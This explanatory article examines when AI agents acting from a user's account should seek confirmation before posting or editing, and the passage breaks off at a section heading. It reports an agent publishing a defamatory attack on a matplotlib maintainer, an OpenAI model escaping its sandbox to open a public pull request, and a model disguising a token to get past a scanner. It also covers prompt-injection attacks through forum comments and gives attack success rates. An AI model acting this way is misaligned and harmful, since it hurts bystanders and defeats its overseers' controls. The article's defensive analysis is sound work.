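# When AI agents should ask before posting or editing from a user's account

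## What does it mean for an AI agent to post from a user's account?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions, such as clicks, typing or calls to other software, one after another. Several companies now sell agents that operate ordinary websites, including ones where the user has an account. When such an agent writes a comment, edits a page or deletes a file, the site records the action as the user's, and other people see the user's name on it. The question of when the agent should ask first comes up most often on user-generated content sites (forums, wikis, review sites and code-hosting sites such as GitHub), where users write most of the pages.

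Suppose a user's printer has stopped feeding paper. The user has an account on a forum for owners of that model, where someone has started a thread about the fault. The user asks an agent to find out whether other owners have fixed it and, if it finds the answer, to reply to the thread. Nearly all of the work is reading, but the reply is a message to strangers under the user's name, in words the user did not write.

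### The agent loop

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as a loop. The user states the task once, at the beginning. Software around the model, usually called a framework or harness, then converts the current page into a form the model can process. The model returns one or more actions, the harness executes them in a browser, and the cycle repeats with the resulting page.

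OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out a version of the loop that works from screenshots:

1. The harness sends the task to the model.
2. It inspects the model's answer for proposed actions.
3. It runs those actions in order.
4. It takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model.
5. It repeats the cycle until the model proposes no further actions.

The agent has only a few possible actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, and take a screenshot. There is no separate action for posting. The harness receives the same kind of instruction, a click at some position on the screen, whether the click runs a search or publishes a comment.

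The model can also return several actions at once, and the harness then runs them all before taking the next screenshot. On a forum, one batch could include typing a reply and clicking the button that publishes it. The model would then not receive a screenshot of the finished reply until strangers could already read it.

Some AI features in browsers have less freedom than this. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with AI features in early 2026. The most restrictive gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive appeared to let it use the browser as a person would. An agent that can reply to a forum thread has this greater freedom.

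### The logged-in session

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, mostly treats each request as separate, so websites usually use cookies to connect one request with the next. After the user enters a password, the forum's server sends the browser a short string, and the browser attaches it to later requests to the forum. *Cookies*, the draft revision of the cookie standard (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), gives the example of a session identifier named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The server looks up the value, finds the matching account, and handles the request as coming from that account. A browser in this state has a logged-in session.

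The cookie identifies an account but doesn't record whether a person or a program clicked. When an agent presses Post, the browser attaches the cookie as it would for the user, and the forum files the reply under the user's name. Sites can detect automation in other ways, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns customers that some sites block agents. If a site accepts the request, it still treats it as the user's.

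van Kesteren and Hofmann call this arrangement "ambient authority": the browser supplies the authorisation automatically, even if somebody other than the user picked the target of the request. Their concern is an older family of attacks, in which one website causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another. An agent adds a new way for the choice of target to come from somewhere other than the user.

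The same draft suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier, so an agent may still have the user's authority many days after the user typed a password. Anyone who obtains the session cookie can have that authority too. When OpenAI closed its Atlas browser, its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told administrators to remind people to handle cookie and session files as sensitive data.

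An agent using a user's session can generally do anything the account can do through the site's pages. On the printer forum, it could read the user's private messages, edit or delete their old posts, and vote, even though the user asked for only one reply. If the user is a moderator, the agent could also remove other people's posts. Some sites require the password again before the most sensitive changes, but usually not before a comment.

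### Own browser, separate browser or access token

How much an agent inherits depends on how it gets to the account.

An agent gets the broadest access when it works in the user's own browser. Anthropic says that when its coding tool Claude Code is used with the Claude in Chrome extension, Claude "shares your browser's login state" and can therefore open any site where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes the same kind of access for the company's coding agent, Codex, and lists LinkedIn, Salesforce and Gmail as typical uses. An agent asked to solve a printer problem through a forum can therefore also reach the user's email account. Site permissions limit this access. By default, Codex asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline.

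ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps its own cookies, so it cannot use the sign-ins on the user's device. When a task needs an account, the user signs in through a form that sends the password directly to the remote browser without exposing it to the model. The session stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, and the agent can keep working after the user shuts down their own computer. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser inside the desktop app that also requires a separate sign-in, because it does not use the user's Chrome profile.

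A separate browser reduces the number of accounts the agent can reach, but not what it can do in an account once the user has signed in. On the forum, an agent in the cloud browser can post, edit and delete just as it could in the user's own Chrome.

Before Atlas closed in August 2026, its agent had a logged-out mode, in which it used no existing cookies and logged in to no account without the user's specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. OpenAI recommended the mode to lower the risk of attackers reaching the user's data or acting as the user. An agent in this mode could have read a public thread about printers but could not have replied as the user.

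An agent can also work without a browser, because many sites offer an application programming interface (API), a set of commands meant for other programs. These sites let users authorise a program through a standard called OAuth. The user approves the request on a consent screen, and the site issues an access token, a string that the program sends with each command. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), OAuth determines whether a given program may act for a given user on a given resource at the moment the site issues the token. The token's scope limits the kinds of command it permits. For instance, a code-hosting site could issue a token that lets an agent read bug reports but not comment on them.

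In principle, a token gives access only to the part of the account that the user chose to share, but in practice the limits can be looser. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that if OAuth is applied to agents unchanged, they end up either reusing the user's own token or using API keys that grant far too much access, and that both destroy the accountability OAuth was meant to provide.

Unlike a login cookie, a token can record who is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, observes that agents today often act indistinguishably from users. It recommends delegation instead, in which the agent proves that it has permission to act for the user and remains identifiable as separate from the user. This is already partly possible, since one OAuth extension can list a chain of acting parties inside the token. However, a forum's readers would see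 this information only if the forum displayed it. An agent that works through web pages under a plain login bypasses such API controls altogether, and the question of whether to ask before posting is most pressing for this kind of agent.

### Sites where strangers write the pages

To do its job on a forum, an agent has to read whatever the registered members have typed, whereas on a bank's website the bank writes nearly all the text. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page or file as an instruction. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers with agents and lists user reviews as one source of it.

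Even a sincere request on a page can lead an agent to post something the user hasn't approved. A member of the printer forum might write, "Everyone with this fault, please post your serial number below." A human visitor would decide whether to comply, but an agent might treat the request as part of its task and publish the user's serial number. OpenAI's guide for developers counts only direct instructions from the user as permission, however urgent the text on the screen may look.

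Forums also put the reply box on the same page as the text an agent is reading, a click or two away and in the same session. To send an email about something in a news article, an agent has to go to another site or tool. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that a stranger's comment on Reddit could steer the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which then replied in the same thread. Other members and their agents then read whatever an agent posts in a thread.

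### Reads, writes and confirmation prompts

A read is an action meant only to obtain information, and it leaves the site's stored content and settings unchanged. Searching the forum and opening a thread are both reads, even if opening the thread raises a view counter. A write changes what the site stores or shows, as comments, edits, votes, follows and deletions do. A public write is one that people other than the user can see. Switching off email notifications for the thread is a write, but not a public one.

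A confirmation prompt is a pause in which the agent describes a proposed action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. It comes after the model chooses an action and before the harness executes it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* shows a typical prompt, which lets the user allow this one action, always allow actions on this site, or decline.

Permission to use a site is different from approval of a particular action, but some products combine the two. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, important actions still go through review after the user allows a website. Anthropic's "always allow" option lets Claude take many actions on a site without asking each time, except for a few protected kinds. A user who lets an agent onto the forum may have approved very few of its later actions or most of them, depending on the product.

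### Example: the printer thread, step by step

With these terms, the task given to the agent looks like this.

1. The agent types the printer's model number and the fault into the forum's search box and submits the search. This is a read, although it involves filling in and sending a form.
2. It opens the thread about the fault and several other results, and scrolls through them. These are reads. The agent is now taking in text from strangers, so prompt injection becomes possible here.
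3. In an older thread it finds a post by an owner who cured the fault by cleaning a rubber roller, and checks that the model number matches. Still a read.
4. It goes back to the thread about the fault and clicks Reply. An empty text box opens, and nothing on the forum has changed.
5. It types a reply that describes the repair. On many forums the text exists only in the browser at this stage. Some save drafts on the server automatically, which makes the typing a write, but one that only the user can see.
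6. It clicks Post. This is the first public write. The forum stores the reply, shows it under the user's name, and may notify everyone who follows the thread.

Clicking "Post" makes the first change that others can see only if the agent follows these steps and clicks nothing else. Forum pages have many other buttons, such as "Like" or "I have this problem too", which the user didn't ask the agent to click. If it clicked one in step 2 or 3, others could already see the result.

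The natural place for a confirmation prompt is between steps 5 and 6, when the reply is complete and the user can read its exact words before anyone else sees them. This matches OpenAI's general advice to developers, which is to let the agent do as much safe work as it can and pause just before the action that creates a risk outside the conversation. If the model returns the typing and the click in a single batch, the harness must hold back the click until the user confirms.

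## Why should an agent ask before it posts or edits?

If an agent asks before it posts, a user who hands over the printer task and goes to lunch may come back to a finished reply that has waited an hour for approval. Four reasons can justify the delay: agents make mistakes, readers take a post as the user's own words, posts reach people who never agreed to deal with an agent, and someone may have written the page to steer the agent. Different reasons apply to different posts and edits. For example, switching off email notifications doesn't send anyone a message, but an agent can still switch off the wrong ones.

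### Agents make mistakes

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) includes an early count of an agent's errors on everyday tasks. Operator was a browser agent that the company released as a research preview in January 2025. Before the release, OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A person could undo eight of these within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

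- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It put the wrong date on a reminder for the user to take medication.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

The rate is outdated, since it describes a January 2025 model with its protections removed. It is also a rough estimate, because five errors in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

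The list is still useful for the kinds of error it contains. The user wanted an email, a reminder and a meal, and the agent got one detail of each wrong. On a forum, the same kind of mistake would put a reply in the wrong thread or recommend a repair for a printer with a similar model number. On a wiki, it might delete the paragraph next to the one the user wanted to correct. A user can catch such an error if the prompt shows the detail that matters, such as the recipient's address or the thread's title. A prompt that read only "Send this email?" would not have been enough. Four of the five errors did not involve publishing, so this reason for asking also applies to private writes.

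OpenAI estimated that its mitigations, primarily confirmation prompts, reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applied equally to the five serious errors, about one serious error would remain in every 200 tasks. OpenAI did not explain the calculation. In a separate test, the finished model asked before a similar share of risky actions (92%), so OpenAI may have counted an error as prevented whenever the agent asked. If so, the estimate assumes that users notice what is wrong when the agent asks.

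Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described Operator's successor. Its section on mistakes gives no comparable error rate for ordinary tasks. OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight. Eight tasks are too few to rule out frequent leaks, because an agent that leaked data in 20% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 17% of the time.

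OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. OpenAI trained a new internal model, which can work on its own for very long periods, to do better. A user who begins an afternoon of research with "don't post anything yet" is relying on the model to remember that instruction. If the harness stops and asks the user before every public post or edit, nothing goes out without the user's approval, even if the model forgets.

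The same account describes an agent that did far more than the situation called for. When its commands kept hanging, it ran one that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it could take effect. OpenAI rated the failure low in severity, and it happened on a company machine, but an agent tidying a user's old forum posts could overreach similarly.

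### A post speaks for the user

Readers of the printer forum treat a reply as testimony from another owner. If the agent writes, "Cleaning the roller fixed mine," they will conclude that the user had the same fault and fixed it by cleaning the roller. But the user's printer still doesn't feed paper, so the agent would be posting a false statement under the user's name, even if the advice is good.

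An agent could easily write that sentence, because most of the posts it has just read take the same form. Checking the repair against the manual would not reveal the problem. Only the user knows what they have done, so only they can check such claims. The same is true of opinions and promises. "I'll upload photos tomorrow" commits the user to something, and a one-star review states a judgement that the user may not hold.

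In its tests of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI classed three kinds of action as "critical": completing financial transactions, changing permissions (on shared documents, for example) and sending high-stakes communications. A forum reply usually won't be high-stakes, but a message to a landlord or an employer might be.

People also hold the named author responsible for words that software produced. In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, that attributed invented quotations to him. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the site admitted using AI to generate them. Its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame. A forum user whose agent invents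 something would be held responsible in the same way, possibly without having seen the text.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The Ars Technica article was about an incident in which readers did not know whom to blame. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers review the changes that other people propose to software. On GitHub, these proposals are called pull requests, and each has a public page showing the changed code and a comment thread.

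In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to make matplotlib slightly faster. According to Willison (2026), the request responded to an issue labeled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark tasks for newcomers. Shambaugh identified the author as an AI agent and closed the request, because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then posted a link to a blog entry of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name. The entry accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened and presented invented details as fact. The agent had also searched the web for personal information about him. It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

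The agent used its own GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, and its own blog, not a person's account. Its GitHub profile presented it as "MJ Rathbun", a scientific coder and crustacean enthusiast. The person who ran it came forward anonymously about a week later. According to the operator, whose explanation Shambaugh published, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. This setup protected the operator's name and data but did not protect Shambaugh.

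#### Would a prompt have helped?

If the operator's account is accurate, a request for approval could have stopped the post, but the operator had chosen not to require one. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own machine. The operator told it to find projects, open pull requests, respond to issues and blog frequently, all on a schedule it managed itself. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Its personality file contained instructions to work things out first and ask only if it was stuck. After rules against being unpleasant and leaking private information, the file read, "Everything else is fair game."

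The operator says they did not read the attack before the agent published it. Shambaugh and a helper reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. A mandatory prompt showing the full text would have kept the post offline until the operator looked at it.

It is uncertain whether the operator would have refused if asked. The operator says that when the agent reported the angry reactions, they replied only "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator left the agent running for six days after the post and has not explained why. The operator had also already told the agent to stop asking, and might have approved the post without reading it.

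The operator may also have been more involved than they admit. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, review or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The evidence that the agent acted alone includes its round-the-clock activity and the speed of its writing, but nobody can verify the operator's story. Gizmodo pointed to an earlier entry on the agent's blog, "Today's Topic", that looked like a template and may hint at human prompting. If the operator did want the attack, asking for approval would not have prevented it, because asking protects other people only if the user is willing to protect them.

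### Other people did not agree to any of this

A person who gives an agent a task accepts some risk that it will go wrong, but the other members of a forum where it posts haven't agreed to that risk. They can't see the agent's instructions or stop it, and they may not realise that they are talking to an agent. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on agents that pressured an open-source maintainer.

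Less dramatic posts also take up people's time. Shambaugh describes a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents that strains maintainers' ability to review them. He had also set up the task that crabby-rathbun took on so that a new programmer could learn from it. Finding the possible improvement, measuring it and writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. In his view, an agent that takes such a task wastes that effort, even if its code works.

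Before a post appears, the user is normally the only human who can consider its readers' interests, and the agent gives the user a chance to do so by asking first. Readers still have no say in the decision, and the site may have rules that the user can't waive.

#### What deletion leaves behind

A user might accept the risk of a bad post on the grounds that they can delete it. Deletion works on the site's current page and on little else. Suppose the agent publishes the wrong repair on the printer forum, and the user deletes it an hour later:

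1. The forum removes the reply from the thread.
2. Members who follow the thread may already have received an email with some or all of the text. The forum can't take those emails back.
3. Other members may have quoted the reply in their own posts. Search engines and web archives may also have copies.
4. An owner who read the advice may already have taken a printer apart.

A wiki normally stores every earlier version of a page, so an unwanted edit stays in the history even after someone reverts it. If an agent adds the user's home address to a page, readers can still find the address in the history after the edit is reverted. Usually only an administrator can hide it completely.

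The matplotlib case shows how a post can spread beyond its operator's control. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where somebody had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica then added false quotations to the public record about him. One of his readers advised him to link to archived copies of the agent's posts in case the operator deleted the originals. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator eventually deleted the virtual machine and the server. That made the agent's internal files unrecoverable, but the operator could not delete the news stories or other people's copies.

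### OpenAI's model and the public pull request

Even a company that acts quickly may be too late. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 was in an internal test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significantly better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step.

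OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which tell participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access, initially blocked it. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened pull request 287 in the public repository.

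OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several participants had already seen it and used the method. Six later record entries cite the pull request. One came from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus had found the pull request and built on its ideas.

The other participants benefited from the post, and nobody suffered an attack like the one on Shambaugh. But OpenAI lost the choice of whether and when to share its result, and it learned that a model could get around a barrier the company had relied on.

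A prompt that the model had to raise itself would probably not have helped. The instruction "only to Slack" already ruled out GitHub, and a model that spends an hour searching for a way past a barrier may not stop to check whether it should. The earlier habit of stopping and returning to the user would have been enough, because the user could have settled the conflict between the two sets of instructions in one sentence.

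An approval prompt enforced by the harness could have worked if the model had no way around the harness. The sandbox was supposed to provide the same kind of guarantee, and it failed. A control on a browser agent would fail in the same way if it intercepted the click on Post but didn't intercept another way of sending the same request.

OpenAI gives another reason not to rely on approving one action at a time. In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable to someone who saw only that step. OpenAI has since added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

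### The page may steer the agent

The speedrun's instructions were ordinary directions for contestants, not an attempt to deceive OpenAI's model, but the model gave them priority over the user's instructions. Attackers exploit the same weakness deliberately through prompt injection. TechInformed reports that OpenAI lists forums, emails, documents and calendar invitations among the places where attackers can put malicious instructions.

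OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) observes that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps with more of the user's work. Attackers gain more from steering an agent that can access a person's accounts. Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some such attacks on AI browsers to persist.

#### Why separating sites does not stop a reply

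A defence for agents can build on the way browsers keep websites apart. An agent might be allowed to read many sites but write only to those its task requires. If a recipe page then contained instructions to send an email, the agent would be unable to follow them, because its task didn't involve the user's email account.

This defence protects the user much less on the printer forum. The user has asked the agent to read the thread and reply in it, so any rule that allows the task must allow both. A reply shaped by a stranger goes to the same site as the reply the user wanted, through the same button and with the same session cookie. Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration on Reddit worked this way.

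An agent's reply might contain something private that the agent read earlier, or recommend a product that the user has never used. Somebody has to check the reply against what the user asked for, and the user is in a good position to do so. A confirmation prompt that shows the complete reply lets the user check it before the agent posts it.

#### How well do agents resist?

Agents' resistance has varied greatly with the type of attack. For the original Operator, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of cases. Instructions in its prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining cases by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which a separate monitor caught.

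In July 2025, OpenAI published more detailed results for ChatGPT agent and compared them with those for two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and the other on o3. The percentages show how often each agent resisted.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempts to extract data, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
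| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Extracting data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Extracting data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

On the last test, about one attack in three succeeded against ChatGPT agent. Although ChatGPT agent is the newer product, it also did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both tests of data extraction in the visual browser. The third row is closest to the printer forum case, because a user who includes a serial number in the task has put it in the conversation, where an attacker may be able to get it. These tests covered only the model's behaviour. In the product, filters, monitors and confirmation prompts provided further protection.

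The rates a year later were much lower, though OpenAI measured them with different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from a 3 August 2026 update on three GPT-5.6 models. Attacks hidden in webpages, emails and other material the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Hidden attacks are the ones that matter on a forum, and they succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones.

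These percentages come from attempts in OpenAI's test environments and do not predict how often a real user will be attacked. Most forum threads presumably contain no attack, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker who made 18 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. One comment in a popular thread could also reach many people's agents.

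A confirmation prompt can catch some of the attacks that get through, but it is less reliable if the model decides when to ask. Text that steers an agent into writing a reply might also steer it into publishing without asking. The harness therefore has to be able to block a post or edit whatever the model proposes.

### Which writes can go ahead without a prompt?

None of these reasons shows that an agent must ask before every write. Three common objections to asking are each right about some writes.

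#### "The user already asked for the post"

The objection to asking first is convincing when the user has supplied the exact words and named the place. If a user writes, "Post 'Thanks, that worked' in this thread," a prompt showing the same words and thread gives them almost nothing new to decide. The remaining risks are that the agent picks the wrong thread or changes the text, and software can check for both.

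In the printer task, by contrast, the user asked for a reply only if the agent found the answer, without knowing what the reply would say. The user approved a goal, and the agent chose the claims and the wording. In OpenAI's 2025 examples, Operator asked even after a clear request. When one user told it to send an email asking for a password reset, it drafted the message and checked with the user before sending. When another told it to delete all the emails under one label, it selected them and asked before deleting, so the user could see whether it had the right emails.

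A broad request gives an agent less authority for a particular post than a specific request does. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had told it to respond to comments and to blog, but says they never told it to attack anyone. A request also doesn't authorise anything the agent adds on its own, such as a vote or a second reply.

#### "Wiki edits can be reverted"

Reverting works well for small text changes to a page with a public history, especially if the page has few readers and somebody checks recent edits. If an agent gets a spelling correction wrong, for example, another editor can restore the old version in seconds, and the mistake will have done very little harm in the meantime.

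However, somebody has to notice an error before it can be reversed. OpenAI called eight of Operator's mistakes easy to reverse, meaning that a person could fix them in a few minutes. On a wiki, that person is often a volunteer who had nothing to do with the task. If an agent makes 200 doubtful edits in an evening, a volunteer could spend a weekend dealing with them.

The objection doesn't hold for edits that reveal private information, because the page history keeps them. It also doesn't hold when readers may act on an error before anyone corrects it, such as a wrong dose on a medical page. Messages on a wiki's discussion pages are more like forum replies than edits, since other editors may read and answer them before the user can remove them.

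#### "A routine reply is low stakes"

Many replies, such as a thank-you or "yes, same model here", do little harm if they are true and the user wanted to say them. The same is true of liking a post at the user's request. Stopping to ask about each of these would take more of the user's attention than it saved.

But the kind of action does not show how much is at stake. Closing crabby-rathbun's pull request was routine for Shambaugh, and the agent answered with an ordinary comment that linked to its attack on him. A system that classed every comment as low stakes would have let the agent post it without asking. The objection therefore holds only for replies with harmless content, and someone or something has to check the content first. It does not cover a reply that makes a factual claim on the user's behalf, discusses a named person, links to something else the agent has written or includes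 information from outside the thread. It also does not cover the printer reply, because that reply gives strangers repair instructions that the user has not tried.

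## How do websites, protocols and browsers mark a write?

Software can hold back a post only if it can recognise one, and a click on Post reaches the harness in the same form as a click on Search. Websites, protocols and browsers declare some differences between reading and writing in advance, and a stranger commenting in a thread usually can't change those declarations. But their designers had other purposes, and none of the declarations identifies exactly the actions that other people can see.

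### HTTP's safe methods

Every HTTP request includes a method, a word for the kind of operation requested. When someone opens a thread, the browser normally sends a GET request, which asks for the page. When they submit a reply, it normally sends a POST request, which gives the server data to process. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, includes posting a message to a bulletin board among its examples of POST.

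The HTTP standard, reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, calls a method "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the browser neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe, and POST is not. This distinction lets search engine operators crawl the web without worrying about causing harm, and lets browsers restrict the automatic use of unsafe methods when handling untrusted content. The standard also recommends something close to a confirmation prompt, in which browsers present safe and unsafe actions differently so that the user "can be made aware of an unsafe action before it is requested".

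A safe request can still have side effects. The server may log it, and following an advertisement may cost the advertiser money. Roy Fielding, one of HTTP's main designers, explained in 2002 that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET request to be safe, but doesn't try to require the same of its results. He held that whoever built the site is at fault if a GET request destroys something, but that doesn't help an agent's user who has lost a post.

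### GET requests that delete and POST requests that search

In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded links in advance so that pages would open faster. According to BitWorking's *I'm sorry I can't kiss it and make it better* (2005), the web application Backpack used GET requests to delete items, so the accelerator deleted users' items when it loaded the delete links. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, wrote that the accelerator also bypassed the JavaScript prompts that developers had put on "delete this" links. These prompts appear when somebody clicks the link, but the accelerator requested the address without clicking.

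Similarly, if the harness requires the user's confirmation only when the model clicks a button labelled "Delete", the model can bypass that step by opening the button's address directly.

The standard in force in 2005 only recommended that GET requests do nothing but retrieve information. Under the stricter RFC 9110, if a site uses addresses such as `page?do=delete` to select an action, its owner must block that action when the request is a GET. But a browser can't determine from the address whether the owner has complied.

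The opposite mismatch is a POST request that only reads. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, note that many sites use POST for searches, for instance when the search terms are too long for an address. Nobody can tell from such a request alone that it is only a search. Sites that use GraphQL, a common query language for APIs, typically send both reads and writes as POST. A harness that asked before every POST request would therefore interrupt the user for some harmless searches.

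*The Safe Response Header Field* (Holtman, 1998) defined a label that a server could put on its response to show that repeating the request was safe. Masinter (2003) recalled that it never reached the standards track because the developers of HTTP software didn't agree that anyone would use it. The label would not have helped an agent decide whether to ask, since the browser would receive it only after sending the request.

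The QUERY method, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a proposed standard in June 2026, avoids that problem. A QUERY request carries its search terms in the body, as a POST request does, but its method marks it as safe before the browser sends it. A harness could let such requests through without a prompt. However, the printer forum's search form will keep sending POST requests until its developers change it, and a badly built site could modify data in response to a QUERY request, as Backpack did with GET requests.

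### Reads that give away private data

A GET request can also disclose information without changing anything on the forum. Suppose a comment in the printer thread tells owners to check for a recall by visiting another site at an address that ends in `?serial=` followed by their serial number. If the agent opens that address, the GET request gives the other site's owner the user's serial number, even though the agent hasn't filled in a form or pressed a button.

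RFC 9110 warns about sensitive data in addresses, and Reschke and colleagues note that servers and other systems are more likely to log an address than the body of a request. Neither warning was written for agents, but the risk is greater for them because a stranger's text can influence which address an agent opens.

Chrome has a separate defence against this. According to Parker, a fixed check restricts the addresses the model composes to known, public ones. An address containing one user's serial number would presumably fail. The check doesn't rely on the model's judgement, so a comment that persuades the model can't bypass it. A harness that lets GET requests through without asking needs a similar rule.

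### What access-token scopes permit

An agent that works through a site's API has firmer limits, because the site can reject its requests. Reddit's API has long had separate scopes for reading posts and comments (`read`), submitting new ones (`submit`), editing or deleting the user's own (`edit`) and voting (`vote`). If an agent's token has only the `read` scope, Reddit will reject its comments, even if a prompt injection has taken over the model.

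These scopes are broad, though. The `edit` scope covers both correcting a typo and deleting a comment. Reddit's `privatemessages` scope covers both reading the inbox and sending messages, so an agent that needs to look up an old message can also write to strangers.

GitHub's older `public_repo` scope gives an app read and write access to public repositories. Its newer fine-grained permissions let the user choose read-only access for some kinds of content and limit a token to particular repositories. But write access to issues, the pages where people report bugs, still covers opening, commenting on and closing them.

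The user also grants a scope before the agent has written anything. In the printer task, the agent could start with a read-only token and request permission to comment once it had a reply ready. The site's consent screen would then appear at about the right moment, but it would describe the permission rather than show the reply. Afterwards the agent could use the same token to post a second reply that the user never asked for. Scopes work well for ruling out kinds of action that a task doesn't need, but someone still has to check what the agent writes.

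### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to outside software. A program called a server offers the model a set of tools, and the software that runs the model, called the client, controls whether each tool call can go ahead. A server for the printer forum might offer the tools `search_threads` and `post_reply`.

Since March 2025, a Model Context Protocol server has been able to describe each tool with four yes-or-no hints. The project's blog post explains what the hints mean and gives their defaults (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

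| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or replace something, not only add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true |

If a server provides no hints, the client should assume that the tool can make destructive changes and reach the outside world. If a server it trusts does provide hints, the client might skip the prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

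This can go wrong on a forum even if the server is honest. A reply only adds text, so `post_reply` would have `destructiveHint` set to false, as the protocol's maintainers recommend for tools that only add things. A client that asked only before destructive actions would publish the reply without asking. `openWorldHint` doesn't solve the problem, because searching a public forum also involves outside content. None of the hints records whether other people will see the result. The safer rule for a forum is to ask before using any tool that isn't read-only, although the user would then also get prompts for private drafts and notification settings.

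#### Hints from an unknown server

A server can claim that a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The MCP specification therefore tells clients not to trust hints unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The final specification calls all of these flags hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

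A false hint does the most harm when it removes a prompt. The user can see a misleading tool title, but may see nothing if a server falsely labels a tool as read-only. Most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it, so the user may have made the important decision by installing it, weeks before the agent posts anything.

Clients also make little use of the hints. According to Model Context Protocol, no client showed them in its approval prompts as of March 2026. The closest thing in wide use was a read-only mode for GitHub, which about 17% of users had turned on. Such a mode suits a research task, but in the printer task it would block the reply the user wants.

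#### Risk from combinations of tools

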